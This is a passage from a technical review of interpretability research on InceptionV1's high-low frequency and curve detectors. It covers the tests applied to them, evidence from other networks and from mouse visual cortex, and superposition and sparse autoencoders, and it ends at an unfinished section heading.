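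An ablation would be a more direct test, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that switches off the high-low frequency detectors and measures the effect on the boundary detectors. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used a suitable method, removing a feature's activity in one layer and finding what changes most in the next. However, he applied it only to the layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, which come after the connection between the two kinds of detector. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) describes training simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise high-low frequency contrasts from a layer's activity. The probes worked best in intermediate layers, which shows where the information is available but not whether later neurons use it.

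Olah and colleagues wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For example, setting neuron 345's weights from high-low frequency detectors to zero should greatly weaken its response to a border between textured and smooth areas, but have little effect on its response to a plain step in brightness. Removing an equal number of other inputs of similar strength should not produce the same pattern.

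Even a successful ablation would show only that neuron 345 uses the signal in the finished network. To find out whether the high-low frequency detectors formed because they help detect boundaries, researchers would have to follow them and the boundary detectors during training, and check whether the high-low frequency detectors still develop when the boundary detectors can't use their output.

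## Curve detectors: the most thorough test, including a hand-built copy

The ten curve detectors of mixed3b have been examined more strictly than any other early family in InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata and his colleagues published a long study of their behaviour in 2020. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, explained how the network builds the detectors and presented a copy of them with hand-set weights.

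The team chose curve detectors as a test case for the dispute over whether neurons have meanings. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which almost everyone agrees networks detect, and a program can draw any number of them for experiments. The neurons are also close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels. But detecting curves isn't trivial, since finding them in all kinds of photographs was arguably still an unsolved problem for conventional software.

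### Four claims

It is fairly easy to show that when a curve detector responds strongly, the picture contains a curve. People who accept that may still disagree about what the neuron does, so Cammarata and his colleagues separated four further claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve itself excites the neuron, not something that tends to accompany curves | Feature visualizations and attribution |
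| Generality | The neuron responds to curves of many sizes, whatever their colour, brightness or texture | Drawings |
| Purity | The neuron has no second function of any importance | Photographs from the whole range of responses |
| Family | Together the neurons cover every orientation | Rotated photographs and drawings |

The researchers had the same kind of evidence for causality as they had for high-low frequency detectors. Every optimised picture showed a curve, even with a diversity term. They also used attribution, a method for identifying which earlier neurons produced the response to a particular photograph.

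Many of the photographs that excite neuron 379 most strongly show clocks, so it could conceivably be a clock detector. The researchers used attribution to test this. They calculated each mixed3a neuron's contribution by multiplying its activity at each position by its weight to neuron 379. They then optimised pictures to excite the mixed3a neurons in proportion to their contributions. The pictures showed curves, not whole objects. Like expanded weights, this calculation ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck, because it treats neuron 379 as a weighted sum of mixed3a activity.

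### Neuron 379 across its whole range

The published photographs for high-low frequency detectors come only from the strongest activations. For neuron 379, the researchers also sampled weak, zero and negative activations. The neuron responds in about 11 per cent of cases, and its average value before ReLU is about −200.

The sample images change gradually from the highest totals to the lowest. The highest totals come from curves like the one in the optimised picture. Weakly exciting images tend to contain curves that are too flat or slightly off the preferred angle. Around zero, most images contain straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative totals come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

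Cammarata then tested this impression by sorting more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. When the team compared his labels with the responses, the four groups separated clearly.

The match was far from perfect, though. Many images he had called unrelated excited the neuron. The attribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of these, and the researchers suggested the neuron was better at finding curves than he was. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also started to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

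They may be right about the faint curves, but this second look was a weaker test than the first. The labelling was done blind, whereas the attribution pictures depend on the neuron's weights. Those weights mostly connect it to earlier line and curve detectors, so the pictures are likely to contain something curved. A second person labelling the same images would have been a more independent check.

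Another problem was that strong responses are rare. Cammarata's sample had equal numbers of images from each band of the response range, but in the full dataset the number of images falls exponentially as the response rises. The neuron usually doesn't respond, and when it does, the response is usually weak and the image usually isn't a clear curve. Most images that count as curves by his labels also produce a weak response or none.

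Labelling errors could explain part of this. Suppose a million images don't activate the neuron and a thousand activate it strongly. If a person mislabels 2 per cent of the first group as curves, that adds 20,000 false curves, twenty times the number of strong responses. For this reason, the researchers didn't publish the usual figures for how many curves the neuron detects and misses.

Instead, they weighted each level of response by its size:

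contribution to expected value = response × probability of that response

For example, if a neuron gives 0 at 900 positions, 10 at 90 positions and 200 at 10 positions, the weak responses add up to 900 and the strong ones to 2,000. The strong responses make up 1 per cent of cases but 69 per cent of the neuron's total output. Share of total output is a sensible measure of importance because later neurons receive the response itself, not a count of how often it occurs.

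By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of neuron 379's output. The researchers considered this figure conservative and attributed the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire, though that is a lot to explain this way. They concluded that any second function would have to be rare. The labels support this conclusion well for strong responses but much less well for weak ones.

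### Drawn curves

Photographs aren't labelled with each curve's radius and orientation, so the team drew curves and varied both. Some of the drawings raised the detector's response to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. These had roughly the same radius and orientation as the curve in the optimised picture. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

On a plot of orientation against curvature, the neuron's responses form a triangle because tightly curved lines excite it over a wider range of angles. Tighter curves contain more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. A straight line contains no curve orientation.

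At the narrow end of the triangle, the neuron responds somewhat to straight edges at the right angle, so it might respond to any shape with an edge in that direction. To check, the researchers drew sharp corners at many angles. The neuron responded when either arm of the corner lay along the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner resembled that curve. When they rounded the corner in steps, the neuron's strongest response grew with each step.

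The same plots also show the study's most awkward result, thin streaks throughout the triangle where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature shifts the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and his colleagues called the neurons "fragile and non-robust" and noticed the same problem in other families, as early as the Gabor neurons of conv2d1.

The claim of generality therefore holds for the overall shape of the plot but not for every pair of neighbouring drawings. The researchers varied only two properties and expected worse cases among all possible changes to the pixels. Adversarial examples exploit this kind of sensitivity.

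Oddly, the neurons also respond a little more to curves with short lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers wondered whether this helps with wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or with fur, or is only a side effect of how the network builds its line detectors. After months of work on ten neurons, they still had no clear favourite.

The evidence that the curve detectors form a family is better. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one detector, its response rose and fell in a bell shape, and the next detector's response rose as the first one's fell. The ten neurons leave some gaps in the full circle of orientations. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill these gaps, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found more curve detectors in combinations of neurons.

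### How the network builds a curve detector

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. It combines Gabor filters into rough line detectors, then combines those into better line detectors and detectors for small curves. In mixed3b, it combines lines and small curves into detectors for larger curves, with a radius of about 60 pixels.

A large curve looks like small curves laid end to end, each pointing in the direction of the large curve at that point. The weights follow this geometry. Olah and colleagues published the five-by-five grid of weights between a small-curve detector in mixed3a and a mixed3b detector with the same orientation. The positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. When the small-curve detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative.

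A simplified version shows what the two grids do together. The following weights are an illustration, for a neuron that detects arches, and show only the top two rows of each grid:

```
  from small arches      from small bowls
   0  1  1  1  0          0 -1 -1 -1  0
   1  0  0  0  1         -1  0  0  0 -1
```

Suppose a small-curve detector has an activity of 1 on its preferred curve, 0 on the opposite curve and 0.3 on a straight line:

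| Picture | From small arches | From small bowls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch along the positive weights | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Straight line along the top row | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Bowl with its lowest part on the top row | 0 | −3 | −3, which ReLU turns into 0 |

Without inhibition, the straight line would produce a response of 0.9. Inhibition removes this response because a straight line excites both kinds of small-curve detector equally. The cancellation is less complete in the real network, where neuron 379 responds a little to straight edges.

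Inhibition may also explain a difference between layers. The curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and Cammarata and his colleagues call these weak responses echoes. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, as one would expect if opposing curves inhibit them.

Small-curve detectors at slightly different angles contribute too. Olah and colleagues found that such a detector has stronger weights on the side of the large curve where its angle fits better. For an arch, a detector tilted to the left would have its strongest weights on the left side.

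The published weights are tidier than a random selection would be. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues showed the connections among four curve detectors a quarter turn apart, chosen for their clean weights and even spacing. They saw no sign of a second cause of excitation in the family's weights, but they found many small weights that they didn't understand.

### A copy with weights set by hand

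In his 2020 slides, Olah asked how researchers could know they weren't fooling themselves. One of his answers was to edit the network. When the team removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 misclassified right-facing animals. His other answer was to rebuild the curve detectors by hand, without training.

Olah made the first version of the copy, and Cammarata extended it. They wrote a small Python program that sets the weights of a five-layer network with hundreds of neurons. They chose the weights themselves, rather than copying any from InceptionV1, to carry out the algorithm they believed it used, from Gabor filters through lines and small curves to large curves.

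The copy has around 50,000 weights, but each family consists of rotated versions of one detector, so there are only about 1,000 numbers to understand.

Cammarata and colleagues showed drawn curves to both networks and reported that the hand-built neurons approximate the original ones across a range of radii and orientations. The copy does not handle varied colours and textures the way InceptionV1 does.

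The hand-built copy is still stronger evidence than a description. Someone can correctly say that small curves excite large-curve detectors along the tangent without knowing how strong the inhibition has to be or how large a total the neuron needs before it responds, but a program needs a number for each. If the explanation had left out an essential step, the mistake would have carried through the layers, and the last layer would probably not have detected curves.

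The copy also helps with two weaknesses of reading weights. Expanded weights leave out ReLU, but the copy is a complete network that researchers can run. Its builders also left out the many small weights they couldn't explain, so its success suggests that InceptionV1 doesn't need them to respond to drawn curves.

The small weights could still matter for other pictures. If they made neuron 379 respond to a particular kind of fur, the copy would lack that response, and comparing the two on drawn curves would not reveal the difference. The copy is good evidence about how curves excite these neurons, but almost no evidence about whether they respond only to curves.

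The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes from its weights, which have the layout the algorithm requires. The hand-built copy shows that the algorithm works, but the match in behaviour doesn't prove that both networks work the same way, since two different programs can produce the same output.

Olah called the copy a "clean room" reimplementation, a term from software engineering. In strict clean-room work, one team describes what a program does and another team, which has never seen the code, builds a new version. Here the same people studied the network and built the copy. They had spent months looking at the original weights and knew what result they wanted.

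### The cost, and circuits cut out by pruning

The team planned to spend a week on ten neurons and worried that these were too few for a paper. The work took months, and they divided it into several articles and came to think that a complete account would take a book. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, so at one month for every ten, studying all of them this closely would take more than eighty years.

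Later researchers have tried to automate part of the work. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues noted that most discoveries of this kind had required close study of single neurons and a lot of human labour. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes manual analysis as impractical for large networks and presents a method that finds a separate circuit for each concept in an image.

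Another way to find a circuit is pruning, or cutting connections out of a trained network, as Hamblin and colleagues did when they compared the size of weights with their estimated effect. Their preferred score for a grid's effect on one chosen neuron *f* is the average, over all positions, of

|a × ∂f/∂a|

where *a* is the output of the grid at one position and ∂f/∂a is how much *f* would change if that output rose slightly. They kept the grids with the highest scores, set the others to zero and did no retraining, so everything that remained had been in the original network.

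For one neuron in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, they cut 12,864 grids down to 13. With only those 13, the neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs still correlated closely with its original responses. The optimised picture for the full neuron looks complicated, but the 13 grids appear mainly to detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre.

They also examined a neuron in the next layer that detects circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and angles, then pruned the network to preserve the neuron's response to a single arc. The remaining circuit still responded to larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. It shared less than a tenth of its grids with a circuit for an arc at another angle. Square corners inhibited the neuron, so it was not responding to just any closed shape. This result, from a different group studying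 a different network, fits the account of InceptionV1, in which circle detectors combine curve detectors for different angles.

Pruning can also test purity. A neuron near the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. Hamblin and his colleagues used pruning to extract a circuit for each. The terrier circuit largely lost the response to cylinders, and the cylinder circuit largely lost the response to terriers. When they divided the same images at random, the two resulting circuits were nearly identical. The neuron therefore has two separate causes of excitation, not one hidden feature that terriers and cylinders share. The same test could be run on neuron 379, comparing the images labelled as curves with those that excite the neuron but were labelled as unrelated. If the "unrelated" images contain faint curves, pruning should yield the same circuit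 for both sets.

A recent extraction method gives more direct support for this account of how curve detectors are built. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the inputs of a feature for upper-half curves in a vision transformer. Colour contrasts feed into a line detector, lines feed into a curve detector, and lines and curves together feed into a more complex curve detector. For whole-image classifications, the method's circuits accounted for about 94 per cent of the transformer's behaviour, compared with 30 per cent for random circuits, but these figures don't measure the curve circuit itself.

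A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may still give a false picture of how the network works. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports evidence of this in language models trained to have few connections, where pruned circuits that looked easy to understand did not seem to match the models' real computations. Pruning also identifies connections that are enough to produce a response without explaining what they do, and writing the weights by hand requires that explanation.

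### Which of these tests high-low frequency detectors have had

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* contains most of the tests that Olah and colleagues thought researchers could adapt from curve detectors, but not all:

| Test | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pictures, with a diversity term | Published | Published |
| Photographs with the strongest responses | Published | Published |
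| Hand-labelled photographs from the whole range | Published for neuron 379 | Not published |
| Drawings | Orientation, curvature, colour, filling and corners | Orientation and frequency ratio |
| Rotation from one detector to the next | Photographs and drawings | Drawings only |
| Incoming weights | Published | Published |
| Use by later neurons | Published | Published |
| Hand-built copy | Published | Not published |

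Schubert and his co-authors do not report labelling any photographs by hand, so the claim that only borders between fine texture and smoothness excite high-low frequency detectors has had a weaker test than the similar claim about curves and neuron 379. Even for neuron 379, clear and imperfect curves explained only 55 per cent of the output, and nobody knows how much of the high-low frequency detectors' output those borders explain.

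The last step of a hand-built copy of the high-low frequency detectors would be easier than the earlier ones. It needs little more than two groups of inputs with opposite weights on the two sides, as in the earlier worked example. But the builder would first have to make the HF-factor and LF-factor out of Gabor filters, so that they respond to fine and coarse patterns at any angle. Schubert and his co-authors explain much less about how the earlier layers compute these factors than about how the detectors combine them, so a copy would test that part of the explanation most severely.

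## Evidence from other networks and from animal brains

Most of the evidence about high-low frequency detectors comes from a single trained network, InceptionV1. The detectors could be an accident of its architecture, its training photographs or its random initial weights. Finding them in networks that differ in these respects, or in an animal's visual cortex, would make that less likely. Olah and colleagues use "universality" for the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

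### The same detectors in other classifiers

For *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and his co-authors looked at other image classifiers and found neurons much like the ones in mixed3a:

| Network | Layer with the detectors | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

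Depth here is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Each detector is a single neuron, not a combination of neurons that the researchers put together, and the detectors in each network form a family that covers the full circle of orientations.

The depths look close, but AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points. The detectors also couldn't appear earlier in AlexNet, because a first-layer neuron's weighted sum of pixels can't measure fine texture.

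Neurons that respond alike may still compute their responses differently, so the researchers also factorised the incoming weights of the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network they found one HF-factor and one LF-factor, again with nearly opposite weights on the two sides. This is better evidence for universality than similar pictures of what excites the detectors, because it also concerns how the networks compute the feature.

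It is less clear how much the detectors depend on the training photographs. Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, where many pictures show a sharp subject against a blurred background. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes, Schubert and his co-authors found only "candidate" detectors, for three directions. They expected the detectors to form with most practical datasets but accepted that someone could construct an artificial dataset that prevented this. Training a network on photographs with everything in focus would show how much the detectors depend on blur. The detectors might still form, since two sharp surfaces can also differ in frequency.

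In their 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues also listed VGG19 among the networks with high-low frequency detectors, but they called their evidence for universality anecdotal because they had not yet spent enough time comparing networks. They wanted researchers to characterise several features and then show that the same features form in many models, rather than merely correlated ones, such as a fur detector in one model and a detector for dogs' bodies in another.

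The 2021 article partly meets this standard, since it compares weights in several networks. But the researchers selected its examples by eye, and it does not report how many networks they searched or how many neurons they rejected.

### Systematic comparisons

Other researchers have compared networks more systematically, usually one whole layer at a time. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) summarises the usual result, which is that early layers tend to match early layers and late layers tend to match late ones. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes early features as broadly interchangeable between architectures.

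Two layers can match without having any neurons in common. Suppose one network has a neuron for fine texture and another for smoothness, with activities of 5 and 2. A second network might have one neuron for their sum, 7, and one for their difference, 3. Both pairs contain the same information, because you can calculate the original activities from the sum and difference, but no neuron in one network corresponds to a neuron in the other. According to *Contravariance Theory*, a 2015 study by Li and colleagues found that some individual features recurred across independently trained networks, while others matched only as groups.

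Comparing weights avoids some of the ambiguity. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, separated the spatial part of the weights from the part that mixes neurons, then measured how similar the main patterns were across VGG-type networks trained on different sets of natural images. The patterns appeared to be the same over a range of layers. This makes it more plausible that networks trained on other photographs would learn the same features as those trained on ImageNet, although a shared pattern of weights may not correspond to a recognisable detector.

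*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) tracked the differences between vision models across layers. Layers at similar positions were the most alike, but strong differences remained, and convolutional networks changed their representations more abruptly than vision transformers did.

Features that recur across networks may also be the easiest for people to understand. Mahner and Lam (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, reduced the object similarities computed from 162 models to a small set of dimensions, and found that dimensions shared by many models were more interpretable than those specific to a few. Their study concerns whole objects, not early detectors. If the pattern also holds in early layers, a feature that researchers have explained is more likely than average to appear in other networks.

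Vision transformers are a harder test of universality than another convolutional network. A transformer cuts the picture into square patches and combines information from all of them, instead of sliding a small grid of weights across the image. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search for matching units in eight models, including vision transformers and image generators. The search compared where in a picture each unit was active and found units that expressed the same concepts across models. Because it relied on correlated activity, it can't fully exclude false matches between units that detect different things in the same place, such as fur and dogs' bodies.

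For early features, the evidence from transformers is mixed. *AttentionViz* (2023) tested a transformer on striped images that varied in frequency and angle. It identified an attention head, one of the components that control which patches exchange information, that links patches with similar angles. High-low frequency detectors also depend on angle, but linking patches by angle is not the same as responding to a change in frequency.

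By contrast, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that edges and lines were obvious in the first-block features of two residual networks but hard to see in those of a transformer, ViT-B/16. However, the comparison put the transformer at a disadvantage. To get feature maps of equal size, the researchers enlarged the transformer's input from 224 to 1,792 pixels across. Each 16-by-16-pixel patch then covered an area equivalent to only two by two pixels at the original size, too small to contain much of an edge.

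A direct test would be to show a transformer the drawings that Schubert and his co-authors made and look for units or combinations of units that respond to texture on one side at a limited range of angles.

### A prediction about animals

If networks and brains learn similar features, researchers might find a feature in a network before physiologists find it in the brain. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that confirming such a prediction would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Entezari and Bair had already made a similar comparison, between AlexNet's blur-sensitive neurons and cells in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual cortex.

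Confirming the prediction requires evidence about single cells, not just a general resemblance between networks and brains. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reports that the early layers of convolutional networks and transformers match human brain activity, recorded with electrodes on the scalp, about equally well. But in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network with random weights matched scans of the human primary visual cortex, V1, better than a conventionally trained one when both received large images. The two did not differ when they received small images like those used in training. Some of the resemblance must therefore come from the architecture, with its small grids, ReLU and pooling.

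### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

The closest match so far comes from mice. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) studied which changes to an image leave a V1 neuron's response intact, using a two-day procedure called an inception loop.

On the first day, an awake mouse looked at 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, the researchers trained four small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They then used the networks' averaged predictions to design new images for particular neurons. On the second day, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded from the same neurons. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses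 to unfamiliar photographs was 0.71, after a correction for noise.

For each neuron, the computer first optimised one image to produce the strongest predicted response, much as in feature visualization. It then made 20 variations by minimising

L = (1/20) × Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ / r_best, 0) − λ × min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to variation Iᵢ, r_best is the response to the first image, and d is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two variations. The first term penalises a variation whose response falls below 85 per cent of the best. The second pushes the two most similar variations apart, and λ sets its importance.

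Pixel distance reflects layout, unlike the diversity term that researchers used on neuron 136 of InceptionV1. If a neuron responded equally well to texture on the left and on the right, the 20 variations would probably include examples of both.

The researchers first tried the method on simulated cells. For a simple cell, all the variations were the same Gabor pattern. For a complex cell, the stripes kept their angle and spacing but shifted position. Some mouse neurons behaved like one or the other, but many showed something new. In one part of the receptive field the pattern changed from image to image, as if the computer had cut pieces at random from a larger sheet of texture, while the other part stayed the same. Ding and colleagues call such neurons bipartite and describe their preferred images with the formula

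image = m_V × T + m_F × I_best

where T is a random piece of the texture, I_best is the first optimised image, and m_V and m_F are masks that select the variable and the fixed part.

They tested this description by building images from the formula and showing them to the mice, along with several controls:

| Images shown to living neurons | Average response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 variations | 75% | Best image |
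| Fixed part plus random pieces of texture | 86% | The 20 variations |
| Random pieces of texture throughout | 31% | The 20 variations |
| Best image altered in random directions | 55% | The 20 variations |
| Photographs similar to the best image | 63% | The 20 variations |
| Best image without its fixed part | 74% | Best image |
| Best image without its variable part | 33% | Best image |

The altered images and the photographs were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20 variations were, but they excited the neurons less than the variations did. So resemblance to the best image doesn't fully explain why the variations work. The neurons also responded weakly to images filled with texture, which shows that the fixed part matters too.

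### Frequency and boundaries

The link to high-low frequency detectors comes from the patterns each part prefers. Ding and colleagues examined 1,200 randomly chosen neurons from six mice. In about 77 per cent of them, the preferred images had a higher spatial frequency in the variable part than in the fixed part, and in about 5 per cent the fixed part had the higher frequency.

They then pasted pieces of photographs into one part of each neuron's best image and used the model to predict the neuron's response. For most neurons, finer detail in the variable part raised the predicted response and finer detail in the fixed part lowered it. The median correlations were 0.09 and −0.14, so the median frequency of the pasted piece accounted for only one or two per cent of the variation in a typical neuron's response.

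To find out whether the neurons respond to boundaries, the researchers used pictures of birds in which people had marked the bird's outline. They replaced the bird and its background with striped patterns, or gratings, that had the same average brightness and contrast. In some pictures the two gratings differed in frequency, in some they differed in angle, and in others they differed in both. A fourth group had a single grating with no outline. For 99.1 per cent of the neurons, the image with the strongest predicted response contained a boundary:

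| Preferred image | Share of mouse neurons |
|---|---|
| Boundary with a difference in frequency only | 39.2% |
| Boundary with a difference in angle only | 21.6% |
| Boundary with both differences | 38.3% |
| No boundary | 0.9% |

The figure of 99.1 per cent compares with a chance level of up to 75 per cent, since the four groups were equally large and three of them had outlines. A more informative comparison is with simulated cells, where 83 per cent of the simple cells and 75 per cent of the complex cells responded most to a single grating. The test also counts only which image drew the strongest response, so it doesn't show how much weaker the response was to the best image without a boundary.

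The experiment held brightness and contrast constant, which ruled them out as explanations. In the photographs used for InceptionV1, both were hard to separate from frequency. The experiment also showed that the two parts of the receptive field lined up with the fine and coarse gratings, regardless of which grating filled the bird. In this respect, the mouse neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors.

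### How close is the parallel?

Ding and colleagues write that the combination of two parts and two frequencies "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and that biological and artificial systems may share this feature. One reason for caution is that the frequency and boundary results are predictions of a model that is itself a convolutional network. If such networks tend to find borders between textures, the researchers could have rediscovered a property of their model.

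The researchers have some evidence that the bias did not come from the model's architecture. They put simulated cells through the same procedure, including training a network of the same design on noisy responses, and these cells did not show the same bias. If the architecture imposed the bias on everything, the simulated cells should have shown it too. For 97 neurons, the researchers also repeated the image-making with a different model architecture and with a different method of synthesis, and the new variations resembled the originals. However, both models learned from the same recordings, and the second also came from research on predicting mouse V1, so they may share some faults.

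The responses of living neurons are the best evidence, and they confirm that images with a fixed part and a shifting texture excite the neurons strongly. They don't isolate the effect of frequency, because the gratings and the pasted photographs were tested only on the model. Showing mice the gratings, with the fine and coarse sides swapped on some trials, would test that effect directly.

The fixed part is a problem of a different kind, because high-low frequency detectors have no obvious equivalent. Their LF-factor responds to coarse patterns in general, at almost any angle. A mouse neuron's fixed part needs a particular pattern in a particular place. Here is an invented example, with one row of pixels from each image:

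```
            variable part     fixed part
 image 1     10  0 10  0      3  4  5  6
 image 2      0 10  0 10      3  4  5  6
 image 3     10  0 10  0      6  5  4  3
```

An ideal bipartite neuron responds strongly to images 1 and 2 but less to image 3, where the gradual change runs in the opposite direction. An ideal high-low frequency detector responds to all three, because each has fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right.

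Ding and colleagues tested a version of the second possibility by letting both parts vary, each with its own texture. The resulting images resembled the original variations less and were less effective, which counts against the idea that the mouse neurons are simply high-low frequency detectors. Applying the mouse procedure to neuron 136 would complete the comparison by showing whether its smooth side is more specific than the drawings suggested.

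The proportions of neurons also differ. In mixed3a, 15 of 256 neurons (6 per cent) are high-low frequency detectors, whereas about 77 per cent of the mouse neurons had the frequency bias. A bias that common looks more like a general tendency of mouse V1 than a sign of a specialised family. Some of the neurons with this bias may be much closer to high-low frequency detectors than others.

The researchers also didn't set out to test the 2020 prediction. They were looking for invariances of any kind, describe the study as exploratory, and bring up high-low frequency detectors in their discussion. They are therefore less likely to have found frequency differences because they hoped to, but nobody specified beforehand what would count as a success or a failure. The two lines of research weren't entirely separate either. Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn for discussing connections between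 their work and neuroscience, and the same name is on the mouse study's author list.

How the mouse builds these neurons is still unclear. Ding and colleagues also analysed a map of synapses in mouse V1 and found that neurons tended to send signals to neurons that tolerate more variation. The analysis covered only 19 sending neurons, and it doesn't show whether a bipartite neuron receives separate signals for fine and coarse patterns, as the detectors in InceptionV1 do.

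### What mice do with texture

A neuron that responds to boundaries between textures does not necessarily help an animal see objects. In *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained mice to touch the side of a screen that contained a square. The mice reached 88 per cent correct in seven days when the square had stripes at right angles to the background. They reached about 71 per cent after 13 days when the square and background had similar natural-looking textures and differed only in how they moved. Two macaques scored above 90 per cent on both tasks in their first session.

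With gradual training, three of four mice learned the second task, but they had memorised the textures. Their score fell to 60 per cent with new textures but stayed at 87 per cent when the researchers removed the motion. Luongo and colleagues found no single neurons in the visual cortex that signalled a figure or its border regardless of texture.

These results are compatible with the findings on bipartite neurons, since a detector for differences in frequency would help little when both textures have the same mix of frequencies. But they suggest that mouse V1 compares textures without identifying which region belongs to an object. The term "boundary detector" may therefore be too strong for these neurons, as it is for high-low frequency detectors.

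### Small models of single brain cells

Researchers can't yet read a brain cell's incoming weights as they can a network's, but they can read the weights of a model that predicts the cell's responses. This is practical only if the model is small. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, found that two convolutional layers were enough to predict the responses of mouse V1 neurons well, and that similar simplifications worked for monkey V1. Two layers is also the minimum for a high-low frequency detector, so the mouse neurons would not need a deep network to compare textures.

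In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) compressed a 60-million-parameter model of monkey V4 into models with 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy. One of these compact models detects small dots. In an earlier version of the study, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), they removed the dot detector's filters one at a time to find which ones made it selective for size.

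The model detects small dots by combining filters in its third layer, none of which detects dots on its own. Four filters respond to the curved corners of a dot, and two others inhibit the model's response when there are large edges. With a small dot, the outputs of the four corner filters overlap and add up to a strong response. With a large dot, they fall in different places and the edges add inhibition, so the response is weak. Recordings confirmed that V4 contains neurons that respond to dots, but did not show that they use this mechanism.

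Cowley and colleagues also found that models of different V4 neurons have similar filters in their early layers and differ mainly in how they combine them. The high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1 likewise share their inputs and differ in how they arrange them. Removing filters from a compact model of a bipartite mouse neuron could show whether the model, like the InceptionV1 detectors, compares a measure of fine texture with a measure of coarse patterns, or produces the same response in another way.

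## Evidence from re-analysis: features spread over several neurons

Researchers have tested high-low frequency detectors and curve detectors mostly one neuron at a time. But a network can spread a feature over several neurons. Researchers who examine each neuron separately can then miss that feature, or mistake a mixture of features for a single one.

### More features than neurons

Suppose a layer has only four neurons and each feature activates two of them. Four neurons form six different pairs, so the layer can represent six features:

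```
  neuron                 1   2   3   4
  curve                  1   1   0   0
  fur                    1   0   1   0
  boundary               1   0   0   1
  green                  0   1   1   0
  fine texture           0   1   0   1
  brightness gradient    0   0   1   1
```

Storing features in this way is called superposition. It works as long as few features are present at once. A curve with a brightness gradient activates all four neurons, but so does fur with fine texture, and a later layer couldn't distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most pictures. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic recall in their informal notes, *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), that simple networks trained on sparse features represented more features than they had neurons.

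In the example, someone who collected photographs that activate neuron 1 would find curves, fur and boundaries, and would call the neuron polysemantic. No neuron represents fine texture alone, so the texture feature would go unnamed.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list of features from the neurons' responses. It approximates those responses by

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the list of all the neurons' responses at one position in the image and b is a constant list, the bias. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, a fixed list with one number per neuron, and a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive. In the example, the direction for curves is (1, 1, 0, 0). During training, the computer adjusts the directions, and the weights that calculate the strengths, to reduce

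(error of the approximation)² + λ × Σᵢ fᵢ(x) × (length of dᵢ)

The second term penalises the total strength of the features, so most strengths end up at zero. A larger λ makes fewer features active at once.

The researcher has to choose λ and the number of directions, and both choices affect which features the autoencoder produces. With too many directions, it may split one real feature into several. The Anthropic team suggested choosing the number that gives the shortest total description of the data. This method recovered the right number on artificial data. At the time, they couldn't rule out that such methods were only "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others".

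### New detectors in the same five layers

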